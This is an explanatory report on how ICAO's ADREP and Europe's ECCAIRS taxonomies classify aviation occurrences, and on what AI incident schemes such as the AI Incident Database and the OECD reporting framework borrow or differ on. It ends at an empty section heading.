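# ICAO's ADREP and Europe's ECCAIRS aviation occurrence taxonomies as templates for classifying AI incidents

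## How aviation occurrence reporting works, and what ADREP and ECCAIRS are

In aviation occurrence reporting, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and airlines tell an authority about events that endangered a flight or could have. Two systems let countries pool these reports. ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting) is run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. ECCAIRS (European Co-ordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems) is the software that European authorities, and now ICAO too, use to collect and exchange the data. Both depend on a taxonomy, a fixed set of fields, permitted values and definitions for describing events consistently.

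Countries need a shared taxonomy to combine their occurrence records meaningfully. Suppose one country counts a passenger who dies three weeks after a crash as a fatality, while its neighbour counts only deaths at the scene. The total of their figures would have no clear meaning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives this reason for a common vocabulary in *The role of Taxonomies*, explaining that data based on different definitions is very difficult to analyse once combined. For deaths, ICAO uses a thirty-day cut-off, which it adopted "for statistical uniformity only".

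### Occurrence, accident, serious incident, incident

"Occurrence" is the broadest term. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs reporting in Europe, defines it as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or that could do so if not corrected. The narrower terms come from ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the thirteenth edition of Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on international civil aviation.

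For a crewed aircraft, ICAO defines an accident as an event between the time the first person boards intending to fly and the time the last one gets off. It must involve a fatal or serious injury, damage that weakens the aircraft and would normally need major repair, or an aircraft that is missing or inaccessible. Serious injuries include a broken leg but not a simple fracture of a toe, and damage limited to a single engine or to small dents in the skin does not qualify. The Air India crash of 12 June 2025, which killed 260 people according to The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*, clearly meets this definition.

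ICAO defines a serious incident as an incident whose circumstances show that an accident was highly probable. It adds that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2025), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes an example. In July 2017 a Boeing 737 took off from Belfast with the outside temperature set to -52°C in its flight management computer, when it was actually 16°C, so the engines gave only 60 per cent of their maximum rated thrust. The aircraft left the ground at the end of the runway, hit an approach light 36 cm tall and flew on to Corfu undamaged.

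An incident is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that affects safety or could affect it. The AAIB classed a 2007 Airbus A340 flight as an incident. Fuel had stopped moving between the tanks, one engine ran down and a second began to lose power, and the crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely on three engines. Some readers may expect this to count as a serious incident. ICAO publishes a list of examples, but separating the two classes still takes judgement because the definition doesn't specify a number for "high probability" of an accident.

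The definitions can also exclude events that investigators consider important. In July 2013 a fire damaged the rear fuselage of an empty Boeing 787 parked at Heathrow. Because nobody was aboard with the intention of flight, the event did not meet the definition of an accident or a serious incident. The AAIB's chief inspector treated it as a serious incident anyway. The investigation traced the fire to the battery of an emergency transmitter and produced fourteen safety recommendations.

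Events in which nobody was hurt are worth investigating partly because the investigations often lead to safety recommendations. According to the AAIB's figures, its field investigations of commercial and emergency-service flights between mid-2003 and mid-2023 covered 126 accidents and 279 incidents and serious incidents. Safety recommendations came from 65 of the accident investigations and 116 of the others. Evidence is also easier to obtain when the aircraft is intact and the crew can explain what they did.

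### ADREP: what states owe ICAO

ADREP entered Annex 13 with an amendment that applied from 12 August 1976. ICAO's *E2 & Annex 13 Reporting* (2026), a set of training slides, divides it into two parts, a taxonomy and a database, and treats ECCAIRS as the tool that implements them. What a state must send depends on the event and on the aircraft's maximum certificated take-off mass:

| What the state sends to ICAO | When | Aircraft covered |
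|---|---|---|
| Notification of an accident, a serious incident or an incident under investigation | With a minimum of delay | Over 2,250 kg, or any turbojet aeroplane |
| ADREP preliminary report on an accident | Within 30 days | Over 2,250 kg |
| Accident data report | As soon as practicable after the investigation | Over 2,250 kg |
| Incident data report, if the state investigated | As soon as practicable after the investigation | Over 5,700 kg |
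| Copy of the Final Report | After its release | Over 5,700 kg |

The lower threshold leaves out most small private aeroplanes. The notification is a plain-language message, and ICAO opens a record in the database when it receives one. The data report comes last and matters most for statistics because it contains the Final Report in coded fields.

A complete coded record of a fatal accident may arrive years after the crash, because Final Reports often take more than a year to publish. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) describes a review of 1,157 fatal accidents between 1990 and 2016 involving aircraft over 5,700 kg. Of the Final Reports that states published, 25 per cent came out within one year and 65 per cent within two. ICAO's *Introduction to ECCAIRS 2* (2026) also says that many states do not yet fully meet their ADREP obligations.

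The rules in the table will soon change. ICAO's governing council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 on 27 March 2026, and it will apply from 23 November 2028, according to ARCM's *Enmienda 20 del Anexo 13*, a briefing from a regional cooperation mechanism for accident investigation. The amendment abolishes the ADREP preliminary report and lowers the threshold for Final Reports to 2,250 kg. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) says the aims are simpler procedures and more comprehensive data. Abolishing the preliminary report seems to lose little, because ICAO's slides indicate that some states were already sending only an updated notification as their preliminary report.

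ICAO and EASA give different accounts of who manages the taxonomy. ICAO states that its Accident Investigation Section maintains it. EASA writes that it gradually took over detailed management because the taxonomy forms the basis of ECCAIRS, and that the result is now called the "ECCAIRS taxonomy". The two accounts are compatible if there are two taxonomies, one contained in the other. ICAO's slides describe them this way, with the full ADREP taxonomy as a subset of the ECCAIRS taxonomy.

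Expert groups contribute to both ADREP and ECCAIRS. The Common Taxonomy Team, which ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team co-chair, writes shared definitions. ICAO has added the mature ones to ADREP, including the occurrence categories (types of event, such as a runway excursion). An Occurrence Validation Study Group also supports ADREP. *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* (Thormodsson, 2026) reports that the group had 47 members from 18 states and five international organisations when it met in February 2026.

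### ECCAIRS: one name for three things

"ECCAIRS" can refer to three things. Most often it means the software, a web platform that EASA develops, hosts and maintains for the European Commission. It can also mean the ECCAIRS taxonomy, which is related to the ADREP taxonomy but larger. And someone who says that a report "is in ECCAIRS" may mean that it has reached the European Central Repository, the database that receives occurrence reports from all EU member states through the software. EU law distinguishes the three. It makes the Commission responsible for managing the repository, and it requires airlines, national authorities and EASA to keep their reports in formats "compatible with the ECCAIRS software and the ADREP taxonomy".

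According to EASA, ECCAIRS grew out of a study of incident reporting systems that the European Commission started in 1989. The study recommended a European co-ordination centre. The Commission's Joint Research Centre then examined whether it could merge incompatible safety data from existing sources and offer a system to member states that had no automated one. By 1995 it had shown that the idea was feasible, and the Commission began work on legislation and on the technology.

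ICAO adopted the ECCAIRS software for ADREP in the early 2000s. Adoption elsewhere was steady but far from universal. By January 2009, about 45 states and 7 international organisations had installed ECCAIRS and were reporting to ICAO in its format, according to *ICAO ADREP* (2024), an article in SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety.

In 2017 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's transport department and EASA decided to move the technical work to EASA and rebuild the system as a central web platform. EASA released the first version of ECCAIRS 2 in 2020. Users of the old version had to install it locally and upgrade the taxonomy themselves. According to *ECCAIRS 2*, an article in ICAO's magazine Uniting Aviation, the old version has received no taxonomy updates since 2019, so an authority that still runs it is coding events with a taxonomy that dates from 2019 or earlier.

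Under a working arrangement between ICAO and the European Union, ICAO's member states can now use ECCAIRS 2 for ADREP reporting. ICAO runs its own copy of the platform. EASA's *European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS) 2* gives countries outside the EU three options: enter their reports in ICAO's copy, typically free of charge; run a full national database on the software for an annual fee that covers EASA's costs; or keep their own system and connect it to the platform through a translation step. Cost is a large part of the appeal, since ICAO's *E2 in support of Annex 13 & Annex 19 SARPs* estimates that developing a national reporting system can cost several million euros.

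### The path of one report

If an airliner registered in Ireland and flown by an Irish airline lands in Spain and narrowly misses a vehicle on the runway, the captain has 72 hours to report the event to the airline. The airline then has 72 hours from learning of the event to report it to the Irish authority, or to EASA if EASA certified the airline. According to EASA's help pages, a reporter using ECCAIRS 2 first answers a few questions to determine which authority should receive the report, then fills in a structured form, and can attach photographs or flight data.

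The Irish authority stores the report in its national database and checks the risk classification. It must transfer the report to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it in the database. Meanwhile, the airline analyses what happened. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the captain's report and final results, in principle, within three months.

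ICAO learns of the event by another route. Spain, where it happened, notifies ICAO, Ireland, and the countries where the manufacturer designed and assembled the aircraft. If Spain investigates and the aircraft weighs more than 5,700 kg, Spain also sends ICAO an incident data report at the end of the investigation. If the captain had reported something milder that no state chose to investigate, Annex 13 would have required nothing, and the report could have gone no further than the European repository. Although the two databases share a vocabulary, they hold different sets of events, so a count from one can't be used to check a count from the other.

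### What EU law asks of reporters, and what it gives them

Regulation 376/2014 has applied since 15 November 2015. Its sole stated purpose is to prevent accidents and incidents, "not to attribute blame or liability". People in listed jobs, including pilots in command, maintenance and design engineers, air traffic controllers and ground handlers, must report any occurrence that may represent a significant risk to safety. Airlines and other aviation organisations, member states and EASA must each also run a voluntary system for reports from anyone outside those jobs and for events or hazards that the mandatory system may miss. Every mandatory report, and as far as possible every voluntary one, must include a common minimum set of data fields, from date and place to a narrative.

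A pilot who reports a mistake is handing over evidence against himself or herself, and much of the regulation deals with that problem. The European Union builds its answer on "just culture": front-line staff should not suffer punishment for acts that match their training and experience, while gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. In practice:

- National databases may not hold names or other personal details.
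- Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of what a reporter supplied.
- Authorities may not use a report against the reporter, or against people it mentions, in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
- States must refrain from proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know of only through a report.

All but the first of these cease to apply in cases of wilful misconduct, or of manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The last is also subject to national criminal law, so a prosecutor in one member state may be freer to act than one in another. Each state must name a body to which staff can complain if an employer breaks the rules.

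Confidentiality rules limit who can see the reports. Safety regulators and accident investigators in the EU can search the whole repository online. Manufacturers, airlines, training organisations and researchers may ask for extracts, and an official decides each request case by case. Pilots and controllers may also ask, but only for information about their own equipment, operations or field of work. Journalists and the general public are not eligible. They can read each member state's annual safety review, which contains aggregated and anonymised information, and any anonymised reports that a state chooses to publish. Annex 13 separately requires states to publish the Final Reports of accident investigations.

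## How an aviation occurrence is coded, and how consistently

Coding converts a written account of an occurrence into entries in fixed fields, so that an analyst can later retrieve, for example, every landing gear failure of the past ten years. This works only if two people who code the same event make the same entries. ADREP and ECCAIRS have detailed rules to keep coding consistent. The evidence, most of it from Europe, suggests that the data have improved but coders still make some predictable mistakes.

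### Entities, attributes and values

ICAO's *ECCAIRS 2 Workshop* (2026), a set of training slides, presents the taxonomy as a nested structure. The top level consists of entities, which are the things involved in an occurrence, such as an aircraft, an aerodrome or an air traffic unit. Each entity has attributes, which are the fields of the record. Each attribute has a definition and, usually, a list of permitted values with their own definitions.

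ICAO's 235-page *ADREP 2000 taxonomy* (2010) lists the status of an aerodrome as attribute 7. The coder chooses from a list that includes public aerodrome (value 6), private airstrip (1) and military airstrip (3). For other attributes, such as the aerodrome's elevation, the coder types in a figure. Lists typically end with 98 for "other" and 99 for "unknown". When coders use these values often, keeping them separate can indicate whether the list lacks a value coders need (98) or nobody established the facts (99).

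### Class and category

Two attributes classify the occurrence as a whole. Occurrence class records its severity, and occurrence category records its type. A runway excursion, for example, can be classed as an accident, a serious incident or an incident.

ADREP uses only those three classes. ECCAIRS has more, partly because European organisations also report problems they find on the ground. In a webinar for the organisations it oversees, EASA (2024) showed that 26 per cent of its occurrences from 2014 to 2023 had the class "occurrence with no flight intended", meaning someone discovered the problem during maintenance. Accidents made up 22 per cent and serious incidents 8 per cent.

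The *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (2022), a European manual of good practice by the Network of Analysts, points out that the choice of class matters because accidents and serious incidents carry legal duties to investigate. If an authority wrongly codes a serious incident as an incident, it may never investigate the event or learn from it. When the damage or injuries are still unclear, the coder can enter "not determined" until the authority decides.

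ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) contains the Common Taxonomy Team's definitions of 36 occurrence categories, though ICAO's workshop used a count of 37. Each category has a short identifier, a definition of about a sentence, and usage notes on what to include, what to leave out and when to add another category. MAC, for instance, covers collisions and near collisions between aircraft in flight, as well as genuine alerts from collision-avoidance equipment. A false alert from faulty equipment belongs under SCF-NP, the category for failures of any system or component other than the engines and propellers. If a controller's mistake caused a near collision, the coder assigns both MAC and ATM, the category for air traffic management.

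The team allows several categories per occurrence because accident prevention requires a record of every relevant element. If an engine fails and the crew then loses control, both belong in the record. Category totals therefore exceed the number of occurrences. Some combinations are forbidden, though. For example, if a crew flies an aircraft into a mountain while fully in control of it, the occurrence counts as controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), which excludes loss of control in flight. A category also need not describe the cause of the occurrence.

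Revisions to the list of categories can create false trends. Before October 2013, coders put passengers' medical emergencies under CABIN, the category for events in the passenger cabin. Since then, medical emergencies have had their own category, MED, so a fall in CABIN events around that date may reflect only this change.

### Events and factors

Two runway excursions may have little in common beyond their category, so coders also use event types to describe each occurrence in more detail. They choose these from a predefined list, which ICAO's *ECCAIRS 4.2.8* arranges in four levels, and can stop at whichever level the evidence supports.

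The Network of Analysts recommends coding all relevant events in chronological order, each with the phase of flight and the entity involved. Its example has four events: a pilot mistakes another aircraft's call sign for his or her own, the pilot deviates from the taxi clearance, the aircraft enters a runway, and a landing aircraft has to go around. A consequence should never be coded alone, so if nobody knows what led to a crash, the coder enters "unknown" as the event before it.

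Factors add detail about events and the reasons for them. Descriptive and explanatory factors each have a subject and a modifier. In a descriptive factor, the subject might be a part of the aircraft, and the modifier records how it was involved. In an explanatory factor, the subject is the person or organisation concerned.

The subjects of explanatory factors come from the SHELL model of human factors. According to SKYbrary's *ICAO SHELL Model* (2022), Edwards developed the model in 1972 and Hawkins redrew its diagram in 1975. The letters stand for software (here mainly procedures, manuals and checklists), hardware, environment and liveware, meaning people, with a second L for relations between people. Analysts use the model to examine how a person interacts with each of the other components. For example, an investigator can ask whether a pilot misread a badly designed instrument or misunderstood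 a colleague, which is more useful than writing "pilot error".

### A landing gear collapse, layer by layer

A coding guide from ULC, Poland's civil aviation authority, gives an example of an event chain in which the main landing gear partly collapses, the aircraft runs off the end of the runway, and it suffers impact damage. To fill in the other layers, we can assume that the gear gave way during the landing roll after a normal touchdown, and that a mechanic had missed a worn part because the inspection instructions were unclear. The record would look roughly as follows. The event names and numbers are ULC's, but the wording of the factors is illustrative.

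| Layer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Occurrence class | Accident, if the damage needs major structural repair |
| Occurrence categories | SCF-NP (component failure) and RE (runway excursion) |
| Event 1, landing | Main landing gear partial collapse or retraction (1321001) |
| Event 2, landing | Runway overrun (2070400) |
| Event 3, landing | Aircraft crash/impact damage (99010151) |
| Descriptive factor | Landing gear part (subject), worn (modifier) |
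| Explanatory factor | Use of inspection instructions (subject), mechanic (person), inadequate (modifier) |

Choosing the categories takes the most thought. ICAO excludes gear collapses during the landing roll from abnormal runway contact (ARC) unless something else qualifies, such as a hard landing, so the aircraft's scrape along the runway is not enough. Runway excursion (RE) applies whenever an aircraft leaves the runway during take-off or landing, whatever the cause. Loss of control on the ground (LOC-G) is less clear-cut. The coder must leave it out if the collapse made the aircraft uncontrollable, but include it if the aircraft was still controllable and the failure led the crew to lose control. Two competent coders could easily differ on this, especially in the first days after the event.

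The order of events matters too. With the first two reversed, the record would describe an aircraft that overran the runway and then broke its gear on rough ground. An engineer looking for weak landing gear would want the original case but not this one. The flight phase is also important, because investigators would ask different questions about a gear that collapsed on landing than about one that collapsed during taxiing. ULC notes that the law does not require a phase for each event, but that proper analysis is often impossible without it.

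The captain, the tower controller and the maintenance company might all report this accident. The authority groups their reports under a single file number so that the database does not show three gear collapses, but each report keeps its own reference. In 2023 EASA received 11,144 reports about 6,852 occurrences, so counting reports would have overstated the number of occurrences by 63 per cent. Each authority issues its own file numbers, so two countries that record the same event can still create duplicates.

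### How good the data are

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012), which accompanied the proposal for what became Regulation 376/2014, found large gaps in the European Central Repository. The database held about 628,000 occurrences, and basic fields were often empty:

| Field | Share of occurrences without it |
|---|---|
| Type of operation (for example commercial or private) | About 57% |
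| Event types | 44% |
| Occurrence category | 34% |
| Local date | 18% |

The Commission attributed the poor quality partly to the taxonomy's complexity and to a lack of standard practice in data entry, which led to missing values and different coding of similar occurrences. Some states also removed so much identifying detail that duplicates were hard to detect. Twenty member states said they never or very rarely used the repository's data.

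Differences in reporting distorted the totals further. France and Germany had roughly equal traffic and fleets, but France collected about 45,000 occurrences a year and Germany about 1,500. French law encouraged reports of any incident relevant to safety and punished failures to report, while Germany had implemented the same directive much more restrictively. Taken at face value, the totals would wrongly make French aviation look far less safe than German aviation. Better coding cannot fix this, because coders only see the occurrences that someone has reported.

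At the global level, problems start with classifying an occurrence as an incident or a serious incident. ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and Doc 9756 Amendments* (2021), a paper for accident investigators in Asia and the Pacific, reports that most data on these two classes reached ICAO's validation group from manufacturers, international organisations, safety associations, the press and social media. States very rarely entered any, which the paper attributes to the time they take to decide whether an incident is serious. To help them decide, ICAO added a flow chart to the 2020 edition of Annex 13.

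### Guidance, validation and risk scores

Coding guidance and mandatory fields have helped. In its evaluation of Regulation 376/2014, the European Commission (2021) found that the regulation had increased reporting and improved data quality. Still, EASA's 2024 webinar lists many recurring errors. Organisations enter Gatwick airport in at least six different ways. They use ATM for navigation errors in which air traffic control played no part, and they use CABIN for medical events even though MED had become a separate category eleven years earlier. Furuta, Okano and colleagues observe that ADREP's developers designed it for trained analysts rather than pilots. European organisations now fill in many of the coded fields themselves, which may be one reason for the errors.

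Official guidance can be inconsistent. For a failure of a helicopter's main rotor or transmission, ULC suggests SCF-PP, the category for engine and propeller failures. ICAO's usage notes put rotor and drive system failures under SCF-NP and expressly exclude them from SCF-PP. For an aircraft that strays off a taxiway, ULC suggests "other", while ICAO's notes call for navigation error, or LOC-G if the crew lost control. Coders who follow the Polish guide will therefore classify these events differently from those who follow ICAO. ULC also notes that the list of event types has no entry for a propeller strike or the loss of a backup system. ICAO is updating the ADREP taxonomy.

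Expert validation catches some errors after the fact. ICAO's Occurrence Validation Study Group, whose members include investigators, regulators, Boeing and Airbus, reviews the class and categories assigned to the previous year's accidents to aeroplanes over 5,700 kg. It also checks the final reports that states completed that year on accidents and serious incidents. This is feasible because such events are few, but no panel could review hundreds of thousands of minor occurrences in the same way.

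The European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) addresses a different weakness, which is that occurrence class depends heavily on how events happened to turn out. According to EASA, the assessor first identifies the worst accident the occurrence was likely to lead to and the potential loss of life, which together give a letter for severity. The assessor then uses a model of safety barriers, such as warning systems and alert controllers, to judge how close the occurrence came to that accident, which gives a number. The letter and number place the occurrence on a matrix. An airliner that barely misses a vehicle on the runway could therefore receive a worse score than one in which turbulence breaks a passenger's leg, though only the turbulence case is classed as an accident.

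EASA and the EU's national authorities must use the ERCS or convert other scores to it, but it is optional for airlines and other organisations. The scheme makes it easier to set priorities, but assessors have to make a judgement about an accident that never happened, and they may disagree. The Network of Analysts had not yet written its guidance on ERCS scores when it published its manual in March 2022.

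### Do coders agree?

Completeness is easy to measure, but to measure agreement, researchers have to get several people to code the same reports and then compare the results. There seems to be no such study of ADREP. The nearest evidence concerns the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the human causes of accidents into levels, from individual errors up to organisational influences.

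Studies of how consistently coders apply HFACS have produced conflicting results. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) tested air traffic controllers and human factors specialists in a military setting and found low agreement. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016) found the scheme reliable, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. Coders in that study were slightly more consistent with their own earlier work than with one another. HFACS coders judge causes, so these findings bear most directly on ADREP's explanatory factors. Coders should agree more easily on a category such as runway excursion, which depends on a visible fact.

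The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) tries to reduce inconsistent coding by using a simpler taxonomy. It follows the general structure of ADREP 2000 but has only three levels, and it includes a category only if people commonly report such events or if the events are rare but important. According to ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*, a relatively simple scheme "greatly increases the quality of the data". The bureau presents this as a guiding principle and gives no measurements, but a comparison of the categories makes it plausible. ATSB's "cabin injuries" category covers both illness and injury, so an Australian coder cannot make the CABIN and MED mistake that EASA keeps finding. However, an analyst who wants to count illnesses and injuries separately has to go back to the narratives.

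### Automated coding

Software could apply the same rules to every report. In *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (2022), Jonk, de Vries and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, an early language model, to predict ADREP categories from a report's narrative alone. They used about 212,000 Canadian reports to which analysts had assigned one or more of 27 categories. The classifier predicted the exact set of categories for 70 per cent of the 42,446 reports not used in training. For 88 per cent, the category it ranked highest was among those the analysts had chosen.

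These figures measure agreement with the Canadian analysts, which can differ from accuracy. If the analysts habitually misused a category, the classifier would learn the same misuse and still score well. The same researchers also trained a classifier to assign 12 human factors labels, such as fatigue and confusion, to reports from a voluntary American system. It matched the full set of labels for only 20 per cent of reports. The researchers suspect that the American analysts often disagreed with one another, which would leave the classifier without a stable pattern to learn. Reports in that system also carried more labels on average, which makes an exact match harder.

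Researchers have since tried more specialised and much larger models. *Utilizing AI for Aviation Post-Accident Analysis Classification* (2025) cites several language models built for aviation text, including Aviation-BERT and SafeAeroBERT. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) tested six general-purpose models on a related task, sorting traffic situations into nominal, warning and hazard. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an accuracy of 83 per cent when its prompt included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models now exist and may well do better. The task is closer to judging severity than to choosing an occurrence category, so it gives little indication of how well such models would choose among 37 categories that can be combined.

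## How AI incident schemes classify events, and what they took from aviation

AI incident schemes borrow aviation's argument for sharing records, and the work behind some of them included studying aviation's legal definitions. The design of their records draws mostly on cybersecurity, product safety and earlier work on AI. None of the main schemes appears to build on ADREP or ECCAIRS, and they differ on basic matters such as whether a near miss counts as an incident.

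### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI systems. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, now runs the database, which opened in November 2020. The database's editors work mainly from press reports and group all reports about one event under a single incident. By 2024 they had indexed more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

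The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* begins its case for the database with aviation. It credits much of the improvement in air safety to a shared archive of past accidents and incidents, and reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. That archive belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, not to ICAO. The paper illustrates aviation's distinction between incidents and accidents with a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them. It also acknowledges that aviation has clear definitions, while experts still dispute what counts as AI. The database's editors therefore accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows with experience.

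Those rules define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The event must also not have been possible without the AI system. Since an allegation is enough, an incident can enter the database from a newspaper article, whereas an aviation data report normally follows an official investigation. Near harms count as full incidents. Incident 8, for example, concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

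By 2022 the editors had a backlog of reports that described a danger but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier for them, the "issue", meaning a harm that has not yet occurred or has not been detected. One example is a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian, so they had no incident to record, but rejecting the reports would have left a serious concern out of the database.

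McGregor and colleagues compare their two tiers with aviation's accidents and incidents, citing the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. The parallel is loose because aviation's accidents and incidents have both happened and differ in their outcome, while an AIID issue may never lead to an event. Their first comparison, with Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue of known software flaws, is closer because security teams can list a flaw in CVE and fix it before anyone exploits it. McGregor and colleagues do take an idea about incentives from aviation. If the law punishes firms for hiding incidents, a lower tier lets a firm disclose an event first and settle its classification later.

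They also introduced the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. If the checkpoint system did misidentify someone, the editors would record one incident and treat each later misidentification as a variant. This saves labour when a popular chatbot makes the same mistake thousands of times. ADREP has no equivalent, so coders give each occurrence its own record.

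Each variant's identifier combines the numbering body, the incident number and the variant number, as in AIID:8.2. If several countries opened AI incident databases, the prefix would distinguish one country's Incident 8 from another's, but two countries could still give the same event separate numbers, as can happen in aviation.

### Optional taxonomies

The AIID has no compulsory coding scheme. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, explained that reasonable people may have good grounds for classifying an incident differently, so the database supports several taxonomies at once. Whoever contributes a taxonomy remains responsible for it. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries:

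| Taxonomy | What it describes | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv1, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University | Harms | Basis on which the harm was unequal (such as race); sector of deployment; tangible or intangible harm; category of harm; whether the harm has occurred |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | Technical causes | Known AI goal; known AI technology; known AI technical failure |
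| MIT AI Risk Repository | Types of risk | Risk domain (23 options); entity responsible; timing; intent |

GMF comes closest to ADREP's factors. For a self-driving car that runs a red light, an annotator might enter driving as the goal, image recognition as the technology and a misread signal as the failure. GMF also lets annotators mark a cause as potential when they infer it from incomplete evidence, as they often must with press reports. But its main fields describe the technology, whereas an explanatory factor in ADREP starts from a person or organisation.

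The larger limitation is coverage. Paeth and colleagues report that 214 incidents carried CSET classifications in 2024 and 188 carried GMF ones. A search by technical failure therefore covered about a quarter of the database. That gap is larger than the one the European Commission found for occurrence categories in its aviation repository. CSET's taxonomy was an illustration of what annotation could achieve, though, and nobody is obliged to complete it.

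### How the OECD turned near misses into hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wanted a definition of an AI incident that governments could share. In its *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) surveyed how other fields define incidents. One of their goals was to align AI reporting with existing regimes, including those for consumer product safety, cybersecurity and aviation accidents.

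Their tables reproduce aviation's definitions of accident, serious incident and incident from EU Regulation 996/2010 on accident investigation, and its definitions of accident and incident from the US Code of Federal Regulations. The European wording closely follows Annex 13, so the OECD's experts saw ICAO's definitions indirectly, through European law. They also had many definitions from other fields, including nuclear power, medical devices and industrial control systems. The survey also gives a reason to prefer "incident" to "accident" for AI. People sometimes use AI to cause harm deliberately, and "accident" would suggest that the harm was unintended.

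The experts first ranked events as hazards, near misses, incidents or severe incidents. They later merged near misses into hazards because they saw no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close to causing an incident. Aviation has the same difficulty, but ICAO lets investigators judge whether there was a "high probability" of an accident.

CSET had found another way around the problem. The stocktaking describes a CSET scale with five levels of severity, from negligible to critical, that gives a near harm the same level as the actual harm. "Severe", for instance, covers cases where a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. Annotators must still decide what almost happened, but the scale groups near misses with similar accidents. The European Risk Classification Scheme has a similar aim in aviation.

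The OECD settled its terms a year later. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which the OECD published in its series of papers on AI, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to:

- people's health, including mental health
- the operation of critical infrastructure
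- human rights, or legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. A serious incident involves death or similarly grave harm, and a disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society.

These definitions draw more on the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, than on aviation, and a reader who knows Annex 13 could easily misread "serious incident". In aviation, the term means that an accident almost happened, whereas the OECD uses it for an event in which someone may well have died, so the nearest aviation equivalent is an accident.

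Merging near misses into hazards also puts very different things under one label. The stocktaking gives poor training data as an example of a possible hazard, and a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian by a few centimetres is also a hazard. The OECD has a "serious hazard" category, but its meaning changed between the two papers. The 2023 text suggested using it where there was a high probability of a serious incident, which resembles ICAO's test. The 2024 definition requires only that a serious incident or disaster could plausibly follow, so it sorts hazards by how severe the harm could be and no longer by how close the harm came to happening.

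### Twenty-nine fields, seven of them mandatory

After defining its terms, the OECD considered what an incident report should contain. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, the AIID, the OECD's portal on product recalls, and the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which the OECD compiles from news coverage. None of these is an aviation taxonomy, and the reporting framework does not mention aviation.

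They kept 29 criteria. Ten "recurrent" criteria appeared in at least three of the four sources, and 19 "complementary" ones appeared in fewer but supplied information that the authors considered essential. The choice of those 19, about two thirds of the total, therefore rests on judgement, while the choice of the other ten depends on which sources the authors used. They could have included aviation's practice of coding events in order only if one of the four sources had already adopted it.

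Seven fields are mandatory:

- title
- description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster)
- type of harm (such as physical, psychological or economic)

The OECD makes the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it optional. Two valid reports of the same event could therefore have nothing to link them except the wording of their descriptions. European aviation law requires a date and place in every mandatory report. The OECD asks for less because it wants anyone to be able to report, including people who may not know which system harmed them. It also allows authorities to make more fields mandatory.

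The third field, on how the system relates to the incident, does most of the causal work. The submitter can choose several of six links. Three are direct:

- The AI system caused the incident, as when a self-driving car misreads a road sign and crashes.
- It contributed to the incident.
- It failed to act, as when a fraud detector misses a suspicious payment.

The indirect links are human error, failure to comply with the law, and "overreliance and intentional misuse". The last value combines two very different problems, which the OECD illustrates with a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic tool and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Better training might help the doctor but would do nothing about the surveillance. An analyst can't tell the two problems apart unless submitters use the accompanying text to explain what happened.

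Other optional fields record whether the incident involved the training data, the model, unintended use or several AI systems interacting. No field records the order of events. If a model gave bad advice, an operator ignored a warning and a safeguard then failed, that sequence would appear only in the free-text description.

### Two standards based on the OECD framework

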